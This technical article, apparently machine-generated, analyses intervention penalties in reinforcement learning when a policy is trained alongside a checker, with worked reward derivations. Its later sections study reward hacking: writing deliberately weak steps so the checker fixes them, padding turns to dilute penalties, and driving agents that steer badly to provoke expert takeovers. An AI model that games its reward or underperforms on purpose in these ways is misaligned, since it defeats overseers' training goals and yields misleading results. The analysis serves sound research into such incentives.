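# Intervention penalties in reinforcement learning: when a policy learns to depend on an external checker

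## Background: a checker inside the training loop

An intervention penalty is a deduction from a machine-learning system's reward each time an outside checker corrects the system's work. Designers use it in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system attempts a task, receives a numerical score (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use these methods to train large language models on mathematics, programming and software tool use. They often give the model help while it works, such as a program that tests each line of code or a second model that reads each step of a calculation. This help tends to raise the share of correct answers, but the resulting model can do badly without it. Designers add the penalty partly to counter that.

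*Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argued, from a short calculation weighing the benefit of help against the penalty, that an intervention penalty lets a model rely on its checker early in training and pushes it towards working alone later, once help adds little. Whether the argument holds depends largely on what the designer penalizes and how training turns rewards into changes to the model.

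### Graders and checkers

Researchers call the model in training the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step. Given the problem 347 × 28, a language model might write 347 × 20 = 6,940, then 347 × 8 = 2,776, and answer 9,716. The model draws each step at random from these probabilities, so on another attempt it may write 347 × 8 = 2,756 and answer 9,696, which is wrong.

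A verifier is any procedure that judges whether work is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, divides verifiers into programs that compare the final answer with a reference, programs that run submitted code against tests or pass a proof to proof-checking software, and language models that act as judges. All three kinds make mistakes. For example, a program that compares answers as text may reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2.

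In the simplest arrangement, the verifier acts as a grader after the attempt is over. It returns a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known result and 0 if it does not, as when it compares 9,696 with 9,716. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, describes graders of this sort. For mathematics, a rule compares the final answer, which the model must write in a fixed format, with the known result. For programming contests, software runs the model's code on test cases. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) also tried scoring every line of the working. A verifier that does this is still a grader, because the scores arrive after the policy has finished, too late for it to repair the attempt.

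A checker is a verifier that runs during the attempt, so the policy can still act on the result. Suppose the policy is computing 347 × 28, has just written 347 × 8 = 2,756, and can request a check of that line. If it makes the request, it learns that the line is wrong, changes 2,756 to 2,776, and submits 9,716, the correct answer. If it doesn't, it submits 9,696. Such a request is a call, and the policy decides whether to make it. *LocalAgent* (2026) describes a model that learns when to call a verifier, on the grounds that hand-written rules cannot easily capture when checking is worthwhile across varied cases.

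Most experiments on calls study calculators, code interpreters and search engines, which supply information without judging the policy's work. The policy still faces the same choice between asking, which may improve its result, and continuing alone. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) uses this multiplication as an example of a problem that warrants a calculator, unlike 2 + 2.

A checker can also read every line without a request from the policy. It passes 6,940, reaches the incorrect 2,756, and intervenes by either flagging the line for the policy to rewrite or replacing it with a corrected line. If the policy writes 2,776 on the first try, the checker reads just as many lines but never intervenes. Sun and colleagues train with a similar arrangement, in which a second model returns a comment and a score after each step. *interwhen* (2026) describes a verifier that tests each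 action a model proposes against the rules of the domain. Because the policy cannot decline inspection in this arrangement, it can reduce interventions only by writing lines that the checker passes.

With either kind of checker, a grader still scores the final answer. The repaired attempt and the attempt with no slip both end at 9,716, so a grader that scores only the answer gives them the same reward.

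### How a reward changes the policy

The update rests on a result called the policy gradient. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* is a recent text that sets out the derivation; *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) credits the approach to Williams, whose version of it goes by the name REINFORCE. Write θ for the policy's adjustable numbers, y for an attempt, π_θ(y) for the probability that the policy produces that attempt, R(y) for its reward, and J for the average reward over all attempts the policy might make. Then

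$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big]$$

The left side is the direction in which changing θ raises average reward fastest. On the right, ∇ log π_θ(y) is the direction that makes attempt y more probable, and it is multiplied by the attempt's reward. The formula holds because J is the sum of each attempt's probability times its reward, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. In practice, the trainer samples some attempts and averages their reward-weighted gradients.

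Raw rewards make these averages noisy, so trainers subtract a baseline, roughly the reward they would expect. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) notes that this makes the estimate vary less between batches. Attempts that beat the baseline become more likely, and those that fall short become less likely. A constant baseline does not bias the estimate, because if every attempt had the same reward, the updates would cancel on average, since the probabilities must add up to one.

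*DeepSeekMath* introduced the way of choosing a baseline that many trainers of reasoning models now use, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network to predict how well an attempt will go. GRPO has the policy attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. For attempt i in a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the group-relative advantage is

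$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The advantage takes the place of R(y) in the policy gradient. GRPO adds limits on how far one update can move the policy, which do not matter yet.

Sun and colleagues use groups of eight attempts. Suppose three of eight attempts at 347 × 28 end at the correct answer, 9,716, and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Three rewards are 0.625 above the mean and five are 0.375 below it, so the average squared distance from the mean is (3 × 0.391 + 5 × 0.141) / 8 = 0.234. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.484. (This calculation divides by eight, as does the formula that *MedLoc-R1* (2026) gives in full; some software divides by seven, which makes the advantages slightly smaller.) Each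 correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77.

If six of the eight attempts had been right, each correct attempt would have received an advantage of only +0.58 and each failure −1.73. If all eight had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states more generally that the spread of rewards within the group drives the update. A small penalty for help can therefore matter more than its size suggests when the attempts' rewards are otherwise equal.

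In this basic form, every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the policy writes 2,756, the checker flags it, and the policy goes on to give the correct answer, 9,716, the positive advantage makes every step the policy took more probable, including the mistake. A pointless call in a successful attempt also becomes more probable. Kumar and colleagues identify this as a main reason why models trained on outcomes alone don't learn to recognize when they need a tool.

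### Why designers charge for help

A policy tends to use more help when its reward doesn't penalize it for doing so, even though providing that help takes resources. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tracked models whose reward depended only on the final answer. In one of them, a seven-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, the number of tool-call turns rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training.

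Running a checker takes computing power and time. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) treats verifier calls as the largest source of additional computation in multi-step reasoning and tries to minimise them while keeping accuracy high. Checking can also multiply the work an agent does. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a study of programming agents, one baseline generates three candidate actions at every step and has a model pick among them, where an unchecked agent would generate one. Sun and colleagues used four of their twenty graphics processors solely for the verifier. The policy must also often wait for the checker's reply before continuing. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, gives latency and computing overhead as the reasons researchers have begun to train models to call tools sparingly.

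These two reasons apply better to calls than to interventions. A policy that makes fewer calls avoids the computation each one would need. A checker that reads every line runs until someone switches it off, whether or not it finds anything, so fewer interventions reduce only the repair work (the feedback, rewritten steps and retries), all of which *interwhen* counts in its running overhead.

The remaining reason is the wish for a policy that works alone. A checker that relies on an answer key is easy to provide in training, but it can't be used on a question nobody has answered. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) criticizes "cognitive offloading", the habit of sending even simple steps to a tool, and penalizes calls on easy problems so that the policy will do that reasoning itself. The penalty does not guarantee this, because a policy can also avoid it by no longer calling the tool, even if it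 then gets more answers wrong.

### Three measures of dependence

The easiest measure is how often the policy uses the checker, counted as calls per problem, the share of problems with at least one call, or, if the checker acts unasked, interventions per attempt. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean the policy needs the help. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Fang and Sun compared two policies built on the same seven-billion-parameter model. The policy trained only on correctness made 0.83 calls per problem and got 91.0% right, while the one penalized for calls made 0.02 calls per problem and got 92.8% right. *Act Wisely* (2026) likewise cut tool use by more than 90% in a model that works with images, and accuracy went up.

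A second measure is the accuracy gain, which is assisted accuracy minus unaided accuracy. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed it at regular points in training by testing the same saved copy of a model with and without a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. They also split the gain into failures that the tool corrects and correct answers that it turns into errors. The gain can be negative, as it was for Qwen2.5-VL, which averaged 48.4% without the tool and 42.2% with it.

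The last measure is accuracy after the checker is removed. This is the same unaided accuracy used to calculate the accuracy gain, but here its level matters, and the useful comparison is with a policy trained without the checker. Ma and colleagues made that comparison by repeating their training with no tool. When neither version of Qwen2.5-VL could use the tool, the one trained without it scored 64.4% and the one trained with it scored 63.6%, so training with the tool had barely reduced unaided accuracy. A test without such a comparison is hard to interpret. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), models that could run code up to step 31 of a long task lost that ability at step 32, and their accuracy on the next step was at most 0.4%. That figure alone doesn't show whether the models had lost skill or the task had always been too hard for them without code.

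The three measures can rank the same policies in three different orders. The figures below are invented examples for three policies, each of which attempts 100 multiplications like 347 × 28 and may call a checker.

| Policy | Problems with a call | Correct with checker | Correct without | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | 93 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 95 | 85 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 72 | 71 | 1 |

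Policy A looks the most dependent by call rate, but it gets only two fewer answers right when the checker is removed. Policy B calls the checker a ninth as often, but every call corrects an answer it would otherwise get wrong, so its accuracy gain from the checker is the largest. Policy C has the lowest call rate and the smallest accuracy gain, yet it is the least accurate of the three without the checker. It has stopped calling the checker without learning to multiply. Designers who penalize calls should worry about this outcome most, and neither the call rate nor the accuracy gain would reveal it.

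Real results can be just as hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues sorted questions by whether the original model could answer them without tools in any of five tries. On the questions it could answer, their trained model called a tool 38.6% of the time, against 82.6% for a comparison model trained with PPO, and was more accurate (87.0% against 77.2%). On the questions the original model could not answer, the trained model called a tool 97.8% of the time. When they removed the tools, scores on general benchmarks were unchanged, with GSM8K at 91.4% against 91.6% before training, and they concluded that their method does not create tool dependence. This is good evidence that the model kept its old abilities. But the original model could already solve 97% of their GSM8K questions without tools, so the removal test covers few of the questions on which the trained model nearly always calls one.

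Sun and colleagues describe two ways to test their policy, "collaborative" with the verifier present and "standalone" without it. In their comparison across model sizes, they report scores for the verifier-trained policy only with a verifier attached. That comparison therefore omits the policy's accuracy after the verifier is removed, which is the measure closest to their claim about autonomy.

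## The break-even condition for relying on the checker

Sun and colleagues' training method, Guided-GRPO, is GRPO with a checker added to each attempt. The policy trains on Geometry-3k, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams. The policy and checker start as copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. Before training the policy, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the checker on 2,792 tutoring dialogues in which GPT-4o had judged the student's steps valid or invalid. They then froze the checker, so if it intervenes less often as training goes on, the policy must be writing something different.

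### One attempt and its reward

An attempt is a conversation between the two models.

1. The policy reads the problem, its own earlier turns and the checker's latest comment, then writes the next piece of reasoning. Its instructions allow three to six short steps per turn and tell it to end with a question for the checker.
2. The checker reads the problem and everything the policy has written, but not its own earlier comments. It returns a comment and a score: 0 if the latest turn contains invented, unsupported or incorrect content, and 1 otherwise.
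3. The policy writes its next turn with that comment in view. The exchange continues until the checker accepts a properly formatted final answer, up to a limit of ten turns.

Sun and colleagues hide the checker's earlier comments from it because they worry that seeing them would lead it to approve a turn just for following its advice. They also instruct the checker to name the error and suggest a direction without working out the answer.

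When the attempt ends, the policy receives a reward with three parts:

$$R = 0.8\,r_{acc} + 0.1\,r_{ver} + 0.1\,r_{fmt}, \qquad r_{ver} = 1-\frac{N_{fail}}{T}$$

Here r_acc is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and r_fmt is 1 if the answer has the required format. The middle part, r_ver, depends on the checker. N_fail is the number of turns that scored 0, and T is the total number of turns. (The paper describes T as a number of steps, but the checker gives one score per turn, however many steps of reasoning the turn contains.)

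In one of the paper's dialogues, the policy has to work out how far to rotate a line to make it parallel to another. It first answered 50°. The checker scored that turn 0, and its feedback gave the correct rotation, 20°, which was more help than the checker's instructions allow. The policy then answered 20°. Under the training reward, this attempt would earn 0.95, made up of 0.8 for the answer, 0.1 for the format and 0.05 for the checker term, since the checker flagged one of two turns. A policy that reached 20° with no flags would earn 1.0, and one that ended at 50° with no flags would earn 0.2. The correction therefore adds far more reward than the 0.05 lost to the flag, at least for a policy that would otherwise have got the answer wrong.

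### Deriving the threshold

A policy does not know in advance whether it will get the answer wrong, so the general comparison has to use probabilities. Sun and colleagues make it in an appendix. They begin by multiplying out the checker term:

$$0.1\left(1-\frac{N_{fail}}{T}\right) = 0.1 - \frac{0.1}{T}\,N_{fail}$$

Every attempt gets the first 0.1, whatever happens. They put it together with the format reward in a constant, C, and write the whole reward as

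$$R = \lambda_{acc}\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda_{pen}\,N_{fail} + C, \qquad \lambda_{pen}=\frac{0.1}{T}$$

The symbol 𝟙[correct] equals 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the accuracy weight λ_acc is 0.8. In this form, the checker term is an intervention penalty, which lowers the policy's reward by λ_pen for each flagged turn.

They then suppose that the policy has reached a critical step and can take it in one of two ways. It can act alone, which they count as no interventions, or it can write a possibly flawed step and let the checker correct it, which they count as one. Write P_alone for the probability of a correct final answer if the policy acts alone and P_help for the probability if it relies on the checker. The expected rewards are

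$$\mathbb{E}[R_{alone}] = \lambda_{acc}P_{alone} + C$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{help}] = \lambda_{acc}P_{help} - \lambda_{pen} + C$$

Subtracting the first from the second removes C and leaves the advantage of relying on the checker:

$$\Delta J = \lambda_{acc}\,\Delta P - \lambda_{pen}$$

where ΔP = P_help − P_alone is the accuracy gain at this step. Training moves the policy towards higher expected reward, so Sun and colleagues conclude that it favours relying on the checker exactly when ΔJ is positive, that is, when

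$$\Delta P > \frac{\lambda_{pen}}{\lambda_{acc}} = c$$

The relative cost c converts the penalty into a probability of being correct. With these weights it equals (0.1/T)/0.8, or 0.125/T.

| Turns in the attempt (T) | Penalty per intervention | Accuracy gain needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 4.17 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 1.25 |

An intervention can help only if the attempt lasts at least two turns, because the policy needs another turn to act on the comment. Attempts are limited to ten turns, so the threshold always lies between 1.25 and 6.25 points. Sun and colleagues report that a policy working with the trained checker typically finishes in two or three turns at test time. If training attempts were about as long, the threshold was usually between 4 and 6 points.

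For a five-turn attempt, the threshold is 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the policy would reach the right answer 60% of the time alone and 70% of the time with a correction. Relying on the checker adds 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 to the expected accuracy reward and the penalty subtracts 0.02, for a net gain of 0.06. The total expected reward is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.74 with the correction and 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.68 without it.

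Now suppose the policy is right 94% of the time alone and 95% with a correction. The gain is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, which is less than the penalty of 0.02. Relying on the checker therefore lowers expected reward by 0.012, even though it makes a correct answer slightly more likely. A designer who wants a policy that works alone may accept losing that small gain in accuracy, but one who will always have the checker available has less reason to.

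In both cases, the gain is the increase in the probability that the *final answer* is right. Even if a correction greatly improves one step, the gain can fall below the threshold if the policy is likely to fail elsewhere. For example, suppose help raises the chance of getting one multiplication right from 80% to 100%, but the policy completes the rest of the problem correctly only 10% of the time. Final accuracy then rises by 2 percentage points, too little to offset the penalty in a five-turn attempt.

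The threshold is also quite low. At five turns, a correction offsets its penalty if it raises the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. To discourage reliance that gained less than 10 points, Sun and colleagues would have needed a checker weight of 0.4 at that length (0.10 × 0.8 × 5), four times the one they used.

### How the length of an attempt changes the price

Because the penalty per intervention is 0.1/T, the same correction can lower the total reward in a short attempt and raise it in a long one. A gain of 2 points adds 0.016 to the accuracy reward, which is less than the penalty of 0.02 at five turns but more than the penalty of 0.01 at ten.

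The derivation treats T as fixed, but attempts differ in length, and relying on the checker usually adds a turn. T should be the length of the assisted attempt. The number of turns the policy would have taken alone does not affect the comparison, because an attempt with no flags has N_fail = 0 and earns the full checker term at any length.

The next flag adds a smaller penalty if the checker has already flagged some turns. In a five-turn attempt with no flags, a slip that takes one more turn to repair would raise the flagged share from 0 to 1/6 and the penalty by 0.017. If two of the five turns already had flags, the same slip would raise the share from 2/5 to 3/6 and the penalty by only 0.010. The threshold for relying on the checker falls from about 2.1 points to 1.25, so the reward discourages reliance least in attempts that are already going badly. The total penalty can't exceed 0.1,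 so a correct, well-formatted answer earns at least 0.9 even if the checker flags every turn.

The policy can also lower the penalty by adding turns, without making fewer mistakes. One flag in a two-turn attempt carries a penalty of 0.05. Three more turns that the checker accepts would reduce it to 0.02, and eight would reduce it to 0.01, even if they added nothing to the solution. In another of the published dialogues, the problem is to find which coordinate on a diagram equals sin 310°. The checker flagged the policy's first turn. It accepted the second, which identified the right coordinate, and asked for the answer in the proper format. The third turn contained only the formatted letter F. Under the training reward, that last turn would have reduced the penalty for the original error from 0.05 to 0.033.

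Padding has some risk because the checker may also flag the extra turn. Suppose an attempt has k flags in T turns so far, and the checker would flag one more turn with probability q. The extra turn changes the expected flagged share from k/T to (k + q)/(T + 1), which is lower whenever q < k/T, meaning the extra turn is less likely to be flagged than the average earlier turn. After one flag in two turns, even a turn with a 40% chance of being flagged would reduce the expected penalty.

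The checker doesn't always pass trivial turns. On a problem about a bar chart, the policy's first turn stated which two bars it needed to add and asked for their values, and the checker scored it 1. On a problem about baseballs in buckets, the policy first asked how many were in one bucket, and the checker scored that 0 for lack of progress. The short conversations at test time also suggest that the trained policy did not pad much. The incentive to pad remains, though, and could matter more with a higher turn limit or a larger checker weight.

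The penalty also depends on how the policy divides its reasoning between turns. Because the checker scores whole turns, two errors in the same turn count as one flag, while the same errors in different turns count as two. In a four-turn attempt, this raises the penalty from 0.025 to 0.05. A fixed penalty for each intervention, with no division by T, would remove the benefit of padding, but a policy could still reduce its total penalty by putting its errors in the same turn. Fixed penalties would also add up without limit in long attempts and could outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

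### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The inequality is much older than Guided-GRPO. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied statistical decision theory to machines that read printed characters, which might be worn or blurred. Chow considered minimizing the expected loss from the machine's decisions, and also minimizing its errors for a given rejection rate, the share of characters it declines to identify. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule and worked out how the error and rejection rates depend on each other.

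Suppose a wrong identification carries a loss of 1, a correct one carries no loss, and a rejection carries a loss of c because a person must then look at the character. If the machine's best guess has a probability p of being wrong, guessing carries a loss of p on average, so the machine should reject when p is larger than c. When p equals c, either choice is equally good; *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), which states the rule for general losses, assigns the tie to rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2 with two possible labels. The machine should then choose a label only if its probability exceeds 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96, so a classifier can follow the rule without estimating the exact probability.

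Chow's rule uses a fixed cost c to cover everything that happens after a case is rejected, so it has no separate term for the accuracy of whoever takes over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that in most real systems somebody must still decide the case and may decide it badly. In their example, a model is poor at recognizing melanomas that lack pigment and passes suspected cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should make the prediction itself, however uncertain it is. In their alternative, learning to defer, a model learns both the task and when to hand a case over, and the cost of each handover depends on how well the other decision-maker does. They proved that the fixed-cost approach is the special case in which the other decision-maker's expected loss is the same for every example.

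Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the corresponding rule. If every error costs 1 and consulting the expert is free, the best system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. They mention that one can add a charge for consulting the expert, and a line of algebra then gives the condition in Guided-GRPO's appendix. Let the expert be right with probability P_expert and the classifier with probability P_model. Deferring costs 1 − P_expert + c on average, while predicting costs 1 − P_model. Deferring is cheaper when

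$$P_{expert}-P_{model} > c$$

This condition becomes ΔP > λ_pen/λ_acc when assisted accuracy replaces the expert's accuracy and unaided accuracy replaces the classifier's. If the expert is never wrong, the difference in accuracy equals the classifier's chance of error, and the condition becomes Chow's rule.

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) penalizes both consulting the expert and using the classifier, so only the difference between the two penalties affects the break-even condition. Sun and colleagues don't penalize working alone, but a trainer could, for instance by penalizing long reasoning. That would make the penalty for using the checker relatively smaller and lower the accuracy gain needed to justify it.

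The condition is also an instance of a more general idea from decision analysis, the value of information. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint a 1966 paper in which Howard defined the value of learning an uncertain quantity as expected profit with the knowledge minus expected profit without it. In Howard's example, a company bidding for a contract knows only that its own costs lie between 0 and 1 and that its rivals' lowest bid lies between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. If it could learn its exact costs before bidding, it would adjust the bid and expect 28/96. The company should therefore pay a cost accountant at most 1/96 for exact figures, and less for imperfect estimates.

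In Guided-GRPO, λ_acc·ΔP is the value of the checker's help and λ_pen is the penalty for using it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes expected benefit as the usual measure for a risk-neutral decision-maker. This measure suits reinforcement learning because the policy gradient also follows average reward. Howard's upper limit also applies, since even a perfect checker can only raise accuracy to 100%, so the gain in accuracy can't exceed the policy's own chance of failure. In a five-turn attempt, a policy that is already right more than 97.5% of the time should not ask for help from any checker, however good.

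### What the 2026 derivation adds and assumes

In learning to defer, the expert takes over the decision, whereas in Guided-GRPO the policy gets a comment and has to finish the problem itself. Assisted accuracy therefore depends on both the quality of the advice and how well the policy uses it. Because the policy continues after the comment, the new condition applies to a step in the middle of an attempt, while the older rules apply to a single decision about a whole case.

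The purposes also differ. Learning to defer aims for the best combination of model and expert, which can mean leaving the model weak where the expert is strong. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with data from two groups, one of which the expert classifies perfectly. A simple classifier trained to fit both groups does badly on each, so the best one fits only the group the expert doesn't classify perfectly. Their training objective also includes an adjustable weight that reduces the influence of examples the expert gets right. Sun and colleagues instead want the policy to take over the checker's work.

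Sun and colleagues also penalize the policy for getting help while it is learning. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) observes that earlier research on deferral largely ignored the cost of consulting experts during training. In Guided-GRPO, the penalty applies only during training. Nobody computes a reward at test time, so a policy will rely on the checker less only if training has already changed its behavior.

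The derivation assumes, among other simplifications, that the checker flags only wrong steps and that the constant C is the same with and without help. But the checker is instructed to ask for a properly formatted answer when the policy fails to give one, and a correct format adds 0.1 to the reward. If relying on the checker also raises the chance of a correct format by 20 percentage points, expected reward rises by 0.02. In a five-turn attempt, this offsets the entire penalty, even if the help has no effect on accuracy.

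The policy can also get help without a penalty, contrary to another assumption of the break-even condition. The checker comments even on turns it accepts with a score of 1, and the policy ends each turn with a question that invites a comment. On one geometry problem, the checker wrote that the policy had relied on a theorem that does not exist and explained how to proceed, but still scored the turn 1. A penalty on flagged turns cannot discourage this kind of reliance, whatever its size.

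Sun and colleagues also consider one critical step at a time, although the value of help at one step can depend on help at another. Suppose success in a five-turn attempt depends on two difficult steps. The policy alone gets each right 2% of the time, and the checker can repair either. Help with just one step raises the chance of success from 0.04% to 2%, which is less than the 2.5-point gain needed to break even. With help on both steps, the policy always succeeds, and the two charges together equal only 5 points of accuracy. Howard had found the same effect in the bidding problem, where learning two uncertain quantities together could be worth more than the sum of their separate values. Applying the threshold correctly therefore requires measuring ΔP with whatever help the policy will receive in the rest of the attempt.

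The most doubtful assumption is that a policy that relies on the checker incurs one intervention and a policy that acts alone incurs none. This would hold if the policy could choose whether to have a step checked, but in Guided-GRPO the checker reads the step either way. A policy that tries the step alone and gets it wrong will therefore usually be flagged too, and will receive the same penalty λ_pen and the same correction.

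## Paying for calls and paying for caught errors

A penalty for calling the checker and a penalty for its interventions can look identical in a reward formula, because both subtract λ_pen from the attempt's reward. A policy can avoid the penalty for calls by not calling, but it doesn't have that option in Guided-GRPO, where the checker is always on.

Sun and colleagues conflate the two situations in their derivation. When the checker is always on, a policy can guarantee a correction only by writing something the checker will reject. Whether doing so increases the policy's reward is a separate question from whether a call to the checker is worth the penalty.

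### Four payoffs at one level of skill

Suppose the final answer depends on one step, which the policy gets wrong with probability ε, its error rate. If a checker reads a wrong step, it passes it with probability δ, the missed-error rate. Assume for now that the checker never rejects a correct step and the policy always repairs an error the checker flags. The constant C is the same throughout, so it drops out.

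In an unchecked attempt, the policy is right with probability 1 − ε and pays nothing.

With an elective call, the policy writes the step and then calls the checker, which incurs a fixed penalty λ_pen whether or not the checker finds an error. The answer is wrong only if the policy errs and the checker misses the error, so it is correct with probability 1 − εδ.

With an always-on checker, an honest attempt is as accurate as an elective call, but the policy is penalized only when the checker catches an error, which happens with probability ε(1 − δ).

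Under the same always-on checker, the policy can instead write a step so plainly wrong that the checker is certain to flag it. The checker always corrects the step, so the policy always reaches the right answer but incurs the penalty each time.

The last column of the table uses the weights for a five-turn attempt (λ_acc = 0.8 and λ_pen = 0.02, so c = 0.025) and sets both ε and δ to 0.2. These error rates are illustrations, not measurements from Guided-GRPO.

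| Situation | Probability of a correct answer | Expected charge | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked attempt | 1 − ε | 0 | 0.640 |
| Elective call | 1 − εδ | λ_pen | 0.748 |
| Honest attempt, always-on checker | 1 − εδ | λ_pen·ε(1 − δ) | 0.765 |
| Deliberately weak step, always-on checker | 1 | λ_pen | 0.780 |

Choosing to call the checker is better than making an unchecked attempt when ε(1 − δ) > c. This matches the appendix's break-even condition, with ε(1 − δ) as the accuracy gain, so the derivation is sound for a policy that is penalized for calls.

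An honest attempt with an always-on checker earns (λ_acc − λ_pen)·ε(1 − δ) more reward than an unchecked attempt. This difference is positive at every error rate as long as the penalty, λ_pen, is smaller than the reward for a correct answer, λ_acc, so there is no threshold error rate above which the checker starts to help.

### When a weak step pays

What the policy can choose in Guided-GRPO is how good a step to write. Subtracting the honest attempt's reward from the weak step's gives

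$$\Delta J = \lambda_{acc}\,\varepsilon\delta - \lambda_{pen}\big(1-\varepsilon(1-\delta)\big)$$

A policy can gain by submitting a plainly wrong step, which the checker catches, because an honest attempt sometimes contains a subtle mistake that the checker misses. The expected penalty rises by less than the full penalty, because the honest attempt would sometimes have incurred it too. In the example, the gain is 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and the added penalty is 0.02 × 0.84 = 0.0168, so the plainly wrong step comes out ahead by about 0.015.

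Setting ΔJ above zero and solving for the error rate gives

$$\varepsilon > \frac{c}{\delta + c(1-\delta)}$$

With c = 0.025 and δ = 0.2, the right side is 0.025/0.22, or about 11%. A policy that errs more often than that gets more reward by writing the weak step. At an error rate of 5%, the honest attempt is worth 0.791, more than the weak step, which is still worth 0.780.

The appendix would give a different answer at a 5% error rate. It compares the weak step with acting alone, which is 95% accurate, and so finds a gain of 5 points against a threshold of 2.5. But the checker is also available during the honest attempt, which is therefore right 99% of the time, so the true gain is 1 point. For any error rate between 2.5% and about 11%, the appendix's comparison predicts that the policy will rely on the checker, while the always-on comparison predicts honest work.

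Repairs can fail, however, and this changes the result far more than the penalty does. Let ρ be the probability that the policy reaches the right answer after a flag. The weak step is then right with probability ρ, while the honest attempt is right with probability 1 − ε + ε(1 − δ)ρ. The weak step pays when

$$\varepsilon > \frac{1-(\rho-c)}{1-(1-\delta)(\rho-c)}$$

If repairs succeed 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.125/0.30, or about 42%. A policy that writes a weak step sends every attempt to a repair that might fail, including the attempts it would have got right on its own.

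The condition depends only on ρ − c, so a 10% repair failure rate deters weak steps as much as raising c from 0.025 to 0.125. With the same failure rate and no penalty, the threshold would still be about 36%. If repairs never failed and there were no penalty, the weak step would be advantageous at any error rate, provided the checker misses some errors.

Guided-GRPO's checker is supposed to give hints rather than answers, which probably keeps ρ well below 1. Sun and colleagues also report that the rate of flagged steps fell during training, whereas widespread weak steps would have raised it. So the incentive exists in theory, but there is no sign that their policy responded to it.

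"Deliberate" needn't imply a plan here. Training can reinforce a poor step simply because good help reliably follows it.

### Under-performance in experiments

The clearest cases come from simulated driving. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a driving policy supervised by an expert, which was a previously trained policy. The expert took over whenever the learner chose an action the expert was very unlikely to choose. The learner could collect driving reward while the expert drove, so it could do well in training by driving dangerously and letting the expert take over. The researchers called this a "trivial solution" and countered it by limiting interventions, with a penalty that rises when the learner exceeds the limit.

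Without the limit, takeovers became extremely frequent and the learner drove straight at the edge of the road. Tested without the expert, it completed none of its routes, while the learner trained with the limit completed 85%. Each experiment was run five times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Takeovers carried no penalty and the expert drove much better than a beginner, so the weak step described above was the best choice.

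Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replaced the expert with a person and removed the driving reward, so the learner had to infer what was valuable from the person's corrections. Without a penalty for interventions, the learner again drove toward the boundary and succeeded on none of its test drives, compared with 83% under their preferred penalty. They ran most of these comparisons only once, with a single participant, but the failure matches the one in the earlier, repeated experiment. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports the same behavior and a 2% success rate without the penalty.

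The evidence is less direct for language models. *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on undergraduate science questions. The model first answers alone. If it is wrong, a teacher model explains the mistake without being asked, and the model tries again. A correct answer after help gets a reduced reward, equal to the average reward of the earlier attempts in the batch. For example, if 60% of first answers are right, a correct second answer gets 0.6.

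Liu and colleagues worried that without this discount the model would learn to wait for help. When they gave assisted answers full reward, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 70.6% with a 27-billion-parameter teacher, and from 75.0% to 71.9% when the teacher was a copy of the original model. Both full-reward results were below the 73.9% reached by ordinary training with no teacher.

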